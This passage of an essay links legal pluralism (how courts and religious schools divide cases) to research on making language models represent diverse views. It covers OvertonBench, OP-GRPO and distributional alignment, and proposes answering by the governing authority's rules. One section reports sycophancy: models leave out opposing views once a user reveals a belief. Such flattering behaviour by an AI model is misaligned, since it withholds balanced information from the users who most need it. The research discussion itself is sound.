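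The margin is narrower where more is at stake for the individual. In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the Court ruled against Northern Ireland's criminal ban on sex between men because the ban concerned a most intimate part of private life. Many people in Northern Ireland supported the ban, so deferring to local morals would have let a majority decide what a minority could do. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that courts should not defer to states at all in conflicts between majorities and minorities, since minorities often cannot protect themselves through elections.

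### Members who cannot get away

When a state leaves a community to govern itself, the community's weaker members can be stuck with rules that harm them. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man. Under a 1939 rule, the tribe accepted as members the children of men who married outside it, but not the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the reservation but could not vote in tribal elections, and they had no right to stay in her home after her death. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim of sex discrimination, and left it to the tribe.

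In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal theorist Ayelet Shachar argues that a state that respects a group's authority can make life worse for members whom the group's rules already disadvantage. Women are especially vulnerable to this because many groups use marriage and descent to decide who belongs.

In the 1990s, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued that a group may run its own affairs as long as its members are free to leave. Another theorist, Susan Moller Okin, answered that the members with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. A girl who left school early and married young may have no money, no qualifications and no friends outside the group. Even someone who can leave may have to give up her family and faith to escape one bad rule.

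Shachar's proposal, which she calls transformative accommodation, has three parts:

- **Division by subject.** The group and the state each govern different parts of the same area of life. In family law, for instance, a religious court could decide who is married in the eyes of the religion, while a state court decides who gets the house.
- **No monopoly.** Neither one controls the whole area, so each needs the other's cooperation to settle a case completely.
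- **Clear options to switch.** At set points, a member who gets no adequate remedy from one authority can take that matter to the other, without leaving the group.

In the Martinez case, such a division might have let the tribe keep its rule of descent while someone else decided whether the children could keep the house. Shachar also expects groups to reform if their members can take disputes elsewhere.

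However, the parts can be hard to keep separate. Under Orthodox Jewish law, a divorced woman cannot remarry unless her husband gives her a document called a *get*. A husband can use this power over money too, by refusing until she gives up property that a state court awarded her. The state cannot issue a *get*, so the option to switch does not help her directly. New York has tried to pressure such husbands. Since 1983, a spouse who files for divorce there has had to swear that they have removed any barriers to the other's remarriage, and since 1992 judges have been able to consider such barriers when they divide property.

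The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev objects to outside pressure for a different reason. He argues that a state that has oppressed a group should be slow to impose reforms on the group's family law, even if that law is unfair, because doing so repeats the earlier injustice. Shachar recognises that pressure can also backfire if a group holds on to its strictest rules to show that it has not given in.

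These are good reasons for care in how a state intervenes, but they do not justify leaving Martinez with nowhere to take her complaint. The objection about trapped members is strongest against schemes that put one authority in charge of a person's whole life. Shachar's scheme gives members more protection than a bare right to leave, if they know about its options and can afford to use them.

### What any scheme has to settle

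Anyone who divides cases among authorities, whether for courts or for an AI model, has four things to decide.

The connecting factor should be easy to check and hard to fake. Residence usually meets this test. Membership of a religious group is harder to verify, because the person and the group may disagree about it. Free choice is the easiest to establish, but in a dispute one side can impose its choice on the other, as happened to people accused of heresy in Cairo.

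The **common minimum** is the set of things no authority may do to anyone. The European Convention is one example. Another is the rule that courts may refuse to apply a foreign law that violates their own basic public policy. The minimum needs to cover enough to help people like Martinez while still leaving local authorities something to decide. It can't be neutral, because whoever writes it has to take a side on some of the disputed questions.

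An **exit** lets a person move from one authority to another, either entirely or for a single matter. Exits are hard to design because one that frees a deserted wife can also help a trader escape his debts. One safeguard is to let people move freely before a dispute begins, but afterwards only if their current authority offers no adequate remedy. Another is to ask who would lose out if the person moved.

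Finally, traditions need a **rule for competing claims**, for cases in which two authorities both have a connection. Rav Nahman put marriage ahead of birthplace, and the New York court weighed all the connections together. A simpler method is to let whoever hears the case first decide it. Under the Tosefta, the early companion to the Mishnah, a person who has asked one sage about a matter of purity should not ask another. European Union law similarly makes a second court wait if the same parties have already brought the same dispute in another member state. This prevents contradictory rulings, but it gives an advantage to whoever files first. Some companies that expected to lose a lawsuit have filed first in a country with slow courts to delay the case elsewhere.

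## Can one answer cover every reasonable position?

Under Overton pluralism, a model gives all the reasonable answers in one response and the reader compares them, whereas a tradition that divides cases among authorities gives each person one ruling. Researchers have defined this goal formally, measured how close models come to it, and trained models to get closer. Most of their work concerns public opinion, and it applies less well to disputes between courts or schools of law.

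### A definition with two requirements

Sorensen and colleagues write R for the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is a reasonable answer to question x. The Overton window for x is then

W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x) for every question. A single response can achieve this by combining all the answers in the window.

The equals sign means that the response must include every reasonable position and no unreasonable ones. For example, suppose that on whether Muslims must pray in congregation, only the rulings of the four Sunni schools and the Imami Shia count as reasonable. W(x) then contains three rulings: recommended, a duty of the community, and a duty of each man. A response fails if it omits any of these or adds a ruling that no school teaches.

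The definition suits only responses long enough to include several answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping similar answers, and then polling again on which answers people consider reasonable.

### Asking the people who hold each view

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts much of this into practice with OvertonBench, a benchmark of 60 questions. Fifteen are political, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 concern everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

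The team recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of the questions. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their view and rated how well each of eight models' answers represented it, from 1 to 5. This produced 28,992 ratings. Participants also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

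A clustering program identified the viewpoints by grouping people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, using the number of groups that separated them best. People approved of 85% of the statements written by others in their own group and 49% of those from outside it. The groups therefore reflect real differences, but their views overlap a good deal.

A model covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it feel represented, and its coverage of a question is

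coverage(M, x) = (viewpoints in W(x) that M covers) / (all viewpoints in W(x))

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions and ranges from 0 to 1. The written definition counts a viewpoint as covered only if a majority of its holders feel represented, but in practice the team required an average rating of at least 4, which can be stricter. If three of a viewpoint's five holders rate an answer 5 and the other two rate it 1, the average is 3.4, so the viewpoint does not count as covered even though most of its holders feel fully represented.

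One question asked people to choose between stricter gun control and broad gun rights, and the votes revealed six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, so its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. One, held by about 61% of participants, was that stricter laws would reduce violence. The other, held by about 5%, was that some regulation is acceptable but people have a constitutional right to own guns. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a weighted version, which weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. For o4-mini, that is 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

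The two versions can give very different results. On a question about carbon emissions, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each covered one viewpoint out of four, so both scored 0.25. But 80% of participants held the viewpoint that o4-mini covered, which favoured regulation, while 5% held the one that Llama covered, which stressed balance with the economy.

### Scores of about 0.4

Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, but only Gemma 3-27B differed reliably from the average, and it scored below it. Rankings also depended on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, while on the everyday questions DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini was near the bottom.

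Poole-Dayan and colleagues then counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models had covered it. This pooled score was still only 0.687, so for nearly a third of the viewpoints, no model satisfied the people who held them. The pooled score is also not quite a target for a single answer, because nobody has shown that people who felt represented by one model's answer would still feel represented if it appeared alongside seven others.

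Models also missed popular views. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that, at 0.530. The team suggests that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes it harder for those groups' averages to reach 4.

The low scores partly reflect how the team built the window. With 1,208 people answering three questions each, about 60 people answered each question. On a question about whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, but only 6.8% of those respondents held any of the four. That is four people, one for each viewpoint. Under Sorensen and colleagues' test, one person in 60 is not enough to make an answer reasonable. OvertonBench has no second poll to remove such views, so a perfect score of 1.0 may not be worth aiming for.

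Scores are much higher when the test is easier. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapted the measure to clinical cases with two possible recommendations. Models usually discussed values that favoured each side before choosing one, and their average coverage was 0.86. But a classifier only checked whether the response discussed those values, so a response can pass by mentioning a view in one sentence and still leave the people who hold it feeling ignored.

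### Why better coverage can look like bias

Many developers aim for political neutrality, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models covering more viewpoints tended to be judged more politically slanted. They compared their coverage scores with data from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), who had asked people to compare pairs of answers and judge which political party the answers favoured. For the seven models and 15 questions that appeared in both studies, the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41.

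With only seven models, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time, so the correlation is weak evidence of a general trade-off. There are still good reasons to expect the two measures to diverge.

A vague, centrist answer can seem fair to both parties while covering very little, because it doesn't give anyone's view in a form they would recognise. An answer that sets out several views in full gives a partisan reader more to object to. Another, less flattering explanation is that a model can cover a popular view simply by taking its side. On carbon emissions, o4-mini covered only the view in favour of regulation, which was enough for a weighted score of 0.80. The same model had the highest coverage on the political questions and ranked as the second most slanted in the earlier study.

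So coverage and neutrality need separate tests. Training a model only to look neutral might make it vaguer, and judging it only on weighted coverage might reward it for agreeing with the majority.

### Newer models

Companies have since replaced all eight models. Because large human studies are slow and expensive, the team also built an automated version, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts how each participant would rate an answer from what they wrote and how they rated other models. On the 15 political questions, Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of any model. The older o4-mini scored higher than all three, at 0.362.

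These predicted scores are rough. The team reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human results, but it replaced only one model's human ratings with predictions at a time and kept the human ratings of the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. The main reason is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked first in Gemini's predictions and seventh in the human ratings. A new model has only predicted ratings, so such an error would go unnoticed.

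GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 over all 60 questions in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026). That study used a different judge, an adjusted version of the benchmark and a prompt that asked for several perspectives, so the score is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.41. Developers have released stronger models since then, but these results give no evidence that coverage improves automatically as models become more capable.

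### Training a model to cover more

The simplest way to get several views from a model is to ask for them. Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead combines a main language model with several smaller ones, each trained on text from a different community. The smaller models comment on the question, and another model merges their comments into one answer. This makes it easy to see where each view came from. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that no method of combining the models can recover a view that none of them contains.

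Fu and colleagues instead trained a single model to give several views without being asked. They call their method OP-GRPO, after group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same question.

They started with about 31,000 descriptions of social situations, each with a list of reference views. More than half of the lists contained near-duplicates, which they removed. They then taught the model a fixed format, a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary, so that a program could pick out each view. During reinforcement learning, the training program repeats these steps:

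1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. A second program measures how similar in meaning each generated view is to each reference view. It masks common words from the question, since sentences that repeat them can look alike even if they disagree.
3. The program pairs a generated view with a reference view if each is the other's closest match and their similarity is above a threshold. It removes both from the pool and looks for the next pair.
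4. It rewards the response for its coverage (the share of reference views with a partner) and for its distinctness (the share of generated views that do not repeat each other). There is also a small reward for keeping to the format.
5. Training makes responses that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

One-to-one matching stops a model from getting credit twice for the same idea. Suppose the reference views are the three rulings on congregational prayer, and a response lists "an established practice", "strongly recommended" and "a duty of each man". If each generated view were matched to its nearest reference, the response would have three matches. Under one-to-one matching, "an established practice" is matched to the recommended ruling, so "strongly recommended" has no match. Coverage is 2/3, and distinctness is also 2/3 because two of the three views mean the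 same thing.

Coverage adds at most 1.5 to the reward and distinctness at most 0.3. The real rewards rise in steps, but if they rose linearly, this response would earn 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, and a response with all three rulings would earn 1.8. If these were the only two responses in the group, the average would be 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.3. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 for the first response and +1 for the second. These numbers set the direction and strength of the training.

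Both parts of the design mattered in tests on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Without one-to-one matching, the model's score on questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 39.4. Without the reward for distinctness, coverage barely changed, but the responses kept getting longer as the model padded them to get more matches. Weighting the two rewards equally also lowered the score, to 43.7.

The table compares the finished system with competing systems. The first score is the average probability, as a percentage, that the response expresses the reference views, as estimated by a program that tests whether one text implies another. The second is the adjusted OvertonBench score.

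| System | Match with reference views | OvertonBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |

On the first test, training beat both prompting and Modular Pluralism by a wide margin, and a small model outscored a far larger one. But the training and test questions came from the same dataset. On OvertonBench, where the questions and viewpoints came from elsewhere, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model. Training still raised the model's score there from 0.337 to 0.428, so some of what it learned carries over to new questions. Part of its lead on the first test probably came from learning what that dataset's lists look like.

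### Views that nobody holds

A language model wrote most of the reference views, which Fu and colleagues describe as human perspectives, and people then reviewed them. Removing duplicates left some lists with only three or four views, so another language model wrote more, again with human review, until every situation had at least five. The team acknowledges that the lists may favour the values of majority groups.

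This teaches the model that every question has at least five sides. The question about congregational prayer has three rulings, so a model trained this way would have to add two more.

A response can match the list well without representing anyone, because the training program checks only whether two sentences are close in meaning. A Hanbali who reads "some people believe that men should attend" may not recognise his school's ruling, because the sentence turns a duty into an opinion and leaves out the report about the Prophet that supports the ruling. OvertonBench provides a better test by asking people who hold a view whether they feel represented.

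Neither method penalises invented positions. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with a second measure, validity:

validity = (generated views that people actually support) / (all generated views)

Suppose one answer to the prayer question gives all three rulings and adds an invented one, that attendance is a duty only in Ramadan. Its coverage is 3/3 and its validity 3/4. A second answer gives only two of the real rulings, so its coverage is 2/3 and its validity 2/2. The first answer would get a higher OvertonScore. It would also earn higher OP-GRPO rewards, since the invented ruling doesn't repeat any other view on the list. Training a model on coverage alone therefore encourages it to keep guessing, because wrong guesses don't lower its score.

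To measure validity, someone has to decide which views in a response are distinct, so that paraphrases do not count as extra positions. Language models are unreliable at this. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) built passages from 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics and asked models how many opinions each passage contained. The models tended to overestimate the number and had trouble with concessions, where a writer grants a point before arguing against it. A response that covers several views will usually contain many concessions.

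### When the user takes a side

One way to avoid invented references is to collect arguments that people have already had. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) does this with WildSCOPE, a dataset of about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities, covering economics, politics and everyday moral conflicts.

Their evaluation method, PLURALEVAL, breaks the comments into single claims, groups the claims that express the same opinion and summarises each group. A language model then judges which of these opinions a response expresses. The method measures coverage and validity, which computer scientists usually call recall and precision.

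Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, because the models left out more of the opposing views. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models also got worse at judging public opinion. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions about a moral conflict. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included the user's belief.

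This is a serious problem for Overton pluralism, because someone who has already taken a side is the person most likely to benefit from hearing the others. On religious and legal questions, developers who train models to ignore what users believe will also need to distinguish a user's opinions from facts about the user. A model should not drop the Hanbali ruling because a user says "I think praying at home is fine," but "I'm a Maliki" identifies the school the user follows and can be a good reason to focus on that school.

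A single response probably covers fewer opinions than PLURALEVAL suggests. In a check of 100 judgements, the language model's judgements matched those of human raters 80% of the time, and most of its errors came from counting a related but subtly different opinion as a match. A peer reviewer also objected that the test counted the views in several responses to the same question, whereas a user normally sees one. Reddit users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to the site.

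Validity also depends on the site, because a view that is well known elsewhere but absent from a thread counts as invalid. F1, the average usually used to combine precision and recall, gives omissions and inventions equal weight. Of the two answers about prayer, the one with the invented ruling has an F1 of 0.86, and the one that leaves a ruling out has 0.80. For someone who wants to know what Islamic law requires, the incomplete answer should score higher, because they can ask again to correct an omission but might act on a ruling that no jurist ever gave.

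### Rulings instead of opinions

None of these studies tests disputes between recognised authorities. OvertonBench deliberately leaves out questions that require specialist knowledge. It asks people whether they believe in God, for example, but not what their religion requires of them.

A general survey would be a poor way to find the schools' rulings. About 1% of adults in the United States are Muslim, so a random group of 60 people is slightly more likely than not to include no Muslims. The full sample of 1,208 would include about 12 Muslims, and perhaps no Hanbalis. The resulting window could easily lack the Hanbali ruling, and a model could then leave that ruling out without lowering its score.

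A survey of Muslims alone would include more followers of each school, but their opinions do not settle what the jurists teach. Feeling represented is also the wrong test here, because a Hanbali who has never studied the subject might be happy with an answer that gets his school wrong.

It would be better to build the window from the books in which jurists recorded their disagreements, and to ask scholars of each school to check the model's account of their own position. Wu and Bodhwani similarly recommend recording, for all such tests, who proposed each viewpoint and who confirmed that it was defensible. They also suggest measuring coverage separately for different groups. They found no work among the 70 they reviewed that did this for Overton pluralism by country or social group.

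Developers would then have to choose whether to count rulings or schools. The Hanafis share their ruling with two other schools, so there are three rulings but five schools. A response that gives all three rulings but never mentions the Hanafis covers 3/3 rulings and 4/5 schools. A Hanafi reader would probably prefer to count schools, because counting rulings lets a model leave out which ruling his school holds. A total score also doesn't show what is missing. For the prayer question, a score of 0.67 could mean that any one of the three rulings is missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises existing studies of Overton pluralism for not discussing which topics models leave out.

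Another problem is that the unweighted score gives every viewpoint the same value, so a court's judgment and a dissent would each be worth half. A response that said "some judges think the law allows this and others think it does not" would cover both without telling the reader which one is binding.

Weighting by popularity can make this worse. If 70% of the public agreed with the dissent, a model that reported only the dissent would score 0.7, while one that reported only the law would score 0.3. The developer could fix this by requiring the model to report each view's status correctly. "The court ruled that the law forbids this, though two judges disagreed" would then earn full credit, but an answer that gave both positions without saying which was the ruling and which was the dissent would not. This requirement goes beyond the formal definition, because W(x) includes only the answers,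 not who gave them or whether they are in force.

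## Should a model give each view as often as people hold it?

An answer that lists every reasonable position can give one person's view as much space as the view of half the population. Under distributional pluralism, a model is instead meant to give each view as often as people hold it.

### Measuring the match

Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic, with respect to a chosen population, if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

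P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y is an answer and g is the group of people. P_H is the share of the group that gives the answer, and P_M is the probability that the model gives it. Researchers have to estimate P_H, usually from a survey, so the target itself is uncertain.

A common measure of the mismatch is total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |P_M(y) − P_H(y)|

Suppose again that 60% of a population would say congregational prayer is recommended, 25% that it is a duty of the community and 15% that it is a duty of each man. A model gives these answers in 80%, 15% and 5% of its replies. The gaps are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the distance is half their sum, 0.20. The model would have to change one reply in five to match the population. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and a distance of 1 means the model never gives an answer that anyone in the population gives.

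A model can have a low distance and still omit a view. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model has dropped an answer that one person in ten chose. Another measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the people's shares to the model's, is infinite here, so it would reveal the omission. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting both the overall distance and a separate check on rare answers.

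### Studying a population

Distributional pluralism suits work where someone looks at many replies together. Sorensen and colleagues' examples are simulating populations, trying out survey questions before paying real respondents, and studying the internet as a record of culture. If a model stood in for 1,000 respondents in a pilot survey and gave the majority answer every time, the results would not show that people disagree.

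They also note that a model copying these frequencies will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people express it, unless developers first restrict the model to reasonable answers.

### The right total and the wrong groups

A model can match the overall split of views in a population while misrepresenting each group within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. The model gives A 20% of the time when it answers for the first group and 80% when it answers for the second, so A's overall share is still 50%.

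| | Share choosing A: people | Share choosing A: model | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If half of a model's users followed the Maliki school of Islamic law and half followed the Hanbali school, the model could give each school's ruling half the time and still misinform every user, by giving each user the other school's ruling.

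The remedy is to measure each group separately, but estimates for smaller groups are less precise. If three of 60 respondents hold a view, the survey share is 5%, but the true share could plausibly be between about 2% and 14%.

Developers also have to decide which groups to use, and many start with demographics. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) presents a method that writes perspectives for different demographic groups and combines the answers it predicts from them. The paper reports that the method's predictions were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to survey results than those of Modular Pluralism, the system of community-trained models.

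However, age, sex and ethnicity are often poor predictors of what an individual thinks. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative on six datasets of opinions and ratings. One language model read some of a person's answers and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model used this value profile to predict the person's other answers. On the four large datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the predictive information in the original answers. They also gave better predictions than demographics did on every dataset that recorded demographics, except a US opinion survey in which political affiliation was highly informative.

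The team then sorted people into groups by profile. Using only two groups preserved 60% of the useful information in a set of toxicity ratings and 51% in the opinion survey, which suggests that much of the disagreement there is between a few groups. Judgements about hate speech and everyday morality did not divide as clearly into groups.

A profile that predicts someone's answers does not show which authority they recognise. A man whose profile stresses strict religious duty might answer as a Hanbali would but belong to another school, so it is simpler and safer to ask him which school he follows.

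### One reply at a time

A researcher sees the whole set of replies, but a person who wants advice usually sees only one. If 5% of people hold a view and the model gives it in 5% of its replies, someone who asks once has a 95% chance of missing it. Someone who asks ten times still has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it, and they would need to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

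In the prayer example, a Hanbali who asked once would get his own school's ruling 15% of the time. Otherwise he would get another school's ruling, stated as the answer, with no sign that the model had in effect chosen it at random. Two brothers who followed the same school could ask the same question and be told different duties. A larger minority would not solve this, because even if the population were split evenly between two views, half of those who asked once would not hear about any given one.

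Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is unsuitable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, such as in customer support. It is also unsuitable for religious and legal advice, since people act on a single reply.

### Stating the shares

A model could instead report the shares in a single answer: "In this population, 60% say it is recommended, 25% say it is a duty of the community and 15% say it is a duty of each man." Everyone who asks then sees the minority view and can tell that it is one. This meets the objection about sampling, but it no longer fits the formal definition, because the model gives the same reply every time, an Overton answer with percentages.

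Models have also been better at stating shares than at reproducing them. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models of the time to match the opinions of particular groups, such as Democrats or women, on politics, global issues and books. GPT-4's average distance from the real shares was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out a string of 30 answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read off its probability of picking each option. Sampling from GPT-4 in the usual way was therefore less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.363.

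They also ran a simpler test with a biased coin. Even when the prompt gave the chance of heads, the probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" were badly off, although the models could state the right figure. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares how models do the same two tasks before and after the later stages of training. It finds that these stages make a model better suited to estimating shares but reduce the variety it needs to imitate a population.

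Even the best score Meister and colleagues report corresponds to misplacing more than a fifth of the population. A current model that can search may do better by quoting a real survey, but many questions have never been surveyed. The Hanbali who asked what he must do would learn that 15% of the population agrees with his school's ruling, which may be true but doesn't answer his question.

### What training does to the spread

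A base model, which has only learned to predict text, tends to give varied answers. Post-training, which turns it into an assistant, usually makes the answers more alike, and pooled rewards are one cause. Researchers disagree about how much valuable variety is lost.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argued that much of the loss is only apparent. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to a small Llama 2 base model and its chat version, and drew five replies to each from both. The chat version's replies shared about twice as many of their words with each other as the base model's did, but they were also about eleven times as long. GPT-4 then sorted the replies by the position they took. The base model had mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the chat version presented both sides far more often. The material that only the base model offered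 was mostly unhelpful text.

On this account, post-training makes replies differ less from one another, but each reply covers more views. That helps someone who asks only once. But covering "both sides" is an easy test to pass on a yes-or-no question, and it does not show whether supporters of either side would recognise their view. Another language model was also used to judge what was unhelpful, and its judgements may favour common views.

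Two studies from 2026 compared models with people on tasks where one long, balanced reply can't replace a variety of replies. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) used reviews of 100 books on the website Goodreads. For each book, they grouped sentences from human reviews by topic, such as the plot or whether the book lived up to its reputation. They then grouped whole reviews into five broad perspectives based on their mix of topics, and checked which topics and perspectives appeared in reviews written by five language models.

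When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 a different invented persona for each review, its reviews touched on 98% of the topics but fell into only 1.6 of the five perspectives on average, compared with 4.9 for human reviews. No model in any set-up averaged more than 2.5. Each review covered a range of topics, but the reviews were much alike. This fits Lake and colleagues' description of variety moving from differences between responses to the range within each one. It also shows that this shift loses the perspective of the reader who cares about one thing and ignores the rest.

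Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, gave five open models three creative tasks: finding new uses for an object, naming unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human response as covered if at least one model response was close to it in meaning. The models covered 35%, 39% and 47% of human responses on the three tasks, while a second group of people of the same size covered about 89% on each.

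The models rarely strayed outside the usual human range, and did so less often than the second group. Their responses stayed near the middle of that range and fell furthest short at its edges, where they missed, for example, stories in fragmentary prose or with characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Making the models' word choices more random raised their reach on the object task from 21% to 50%, but also produced more responses that resembled nothing a person had written. When several models were pooled, each added model helped less than the one before.

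These were mostly small models, and results for unusual fan-fiction styles may not apply to schools of law. But asking a model repeatedly in the hope of finding a minority position relies on the part of the range that the models reach least.

In the doctoral dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) tested whether a model can still adapt to a particular person or group after post-training. In each test, the model received some examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and had to predict the next one. Across 76 comparisons of a base model with its assistant version, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, examples helped the assistant versions about as much as they helped the base models.

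The dissertation proposes Spectrum Tuning as a remedy. This method trains the base model on part of a collection of more than 90 tasks, each with many acceptable answers, and keeps the rest for testing. The model is given a description of the task followed by a series of answers in random order, and learns to predict only the answers. Since the description alone doesn't determine which answer comes first, the model predicts best when its probabilities match the distribution of real answers. The table gives results from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) on survey questions, drawn from many countries, that the models had not trained on. The results are measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, for which lower is again better.

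| Model | Base version | Assistant version | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, the assistant version was further from the target than the base version was in 20 of 21 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning improved on the base version in 10, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. But models tuned this way generally score below the assistants on standard tests of ability, so they are better suited to simulating a survey than to answering the public.

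Larger models may not solve the problem. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that bigger models give more varied answers than smaller ones before post-training but less varied answers after it, probably because they fit the post-training examples more closely. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 and found that the same sequence of training stages lost variety at different points depending on the data. Outsiders can't easily repeat these comparisons on the strongest systems because companies often keep the base versions of their models private.

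### Whose shares?

Even if a developer solves all of this and can match any distribution exactly, it still has to choose which distribution to match when authorities disagree. It could reasonably use the number of people who follow each school, the number of scholars who teach each ruling, or each ruling's standing in law, and these can differ widely. The figures below describe an invented country where most Muslims are Shafi'i, a famous Hanbali college trains many of the scholars, and the official fatwa council has adopted the Shafi'i ruling.

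| What the developer counts | Recommended | Duty of the community | Duty of each man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Scholars | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Legal standing | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A model that matched the followers perfectly would be a distance of 0.30 from the scholars and 0.40 from the law. One that matched the scholars would be 0.65 from the law. The definition takes the group g as given, so it provides no basis for choosing one row over another.

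Equal treatment also gives different results depending on whether a developer counts schools or rulings. A developer might follow Sultan Baybars, who gave each of the four Sunni schools a chief judge, and give each school a quarter of the replies. Because the Hanafis and Malikis share the ruling "recommended", it would appear in half the replies, and the other two rulings would appear in a quarter each. If the developer counted rulings instead, each ruling would get a third. Wu and Bodhwani warn more generally that when every component gets equal weight, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

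A model that gives each view as often as people hold it can misstate the law. When the US Supreme Court divides five to four, a model that matched the justices' votes would present the dissent as the law in four out of nine replies. A model that matched public opinion might do so even more often.

Wu and Bodhwani separate finding out what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it, and ask developers to state which they are doing. Sometimes the user has already made that choice. For example, someone who asks how many Muslims in Singapore think they must attend the mosque has specified the population and what to count. A survey can't supply either of these if the user only asks "Must I attend?"

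## Should a model apply the rules of the authority that governs the case?

Under jurisdictional pluralism, a model would answer a question by the rules of the authority that governs the case. If a man asks whether he must attend the mosque, the model would apply the rules of the school of law he follows, because a survey can't settle the question. No standard proposal for AI models goes by this name. The idea draws on separate work in law, philosophy and AI, and on the rules that courts and religious communities use to divide cases.

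### Six steps

The table shows the procedure applied to two questions. A tenant in Berlin asks whether a landlord may demand four months' rent as a deposit, and a Hanbali man asks whether he has to pray in congregation.

| Step | What the model does | The tenant | The Hanbali man |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Classify the question** | Decides whether it concerns a fact, a value or a rule, and on what subject | A rule of tenancy law | A rule of worship |
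| **2. Find the connecting factor** | Looks for the fact that ties the case to an authority | The flat is in Berlin | He follows the Hanbali school |
| **3. Select the authority** | Picks the one that this fact points to | German law | Hanbali jurists |
| **4. Answer by its rules** | Applies them, including the exceptions | No, the limit is three months' rent, excluding running costs | Yes, unless he has an excuse such as illness |
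| **5. Name the authority** | Lets the user spot a wrong choice | "Under German law" | "According to the Hanbali school" |
| **6. Apply the common minimum** | Refuses to help with what no authority may do to anyone | Not affected | Not affected |

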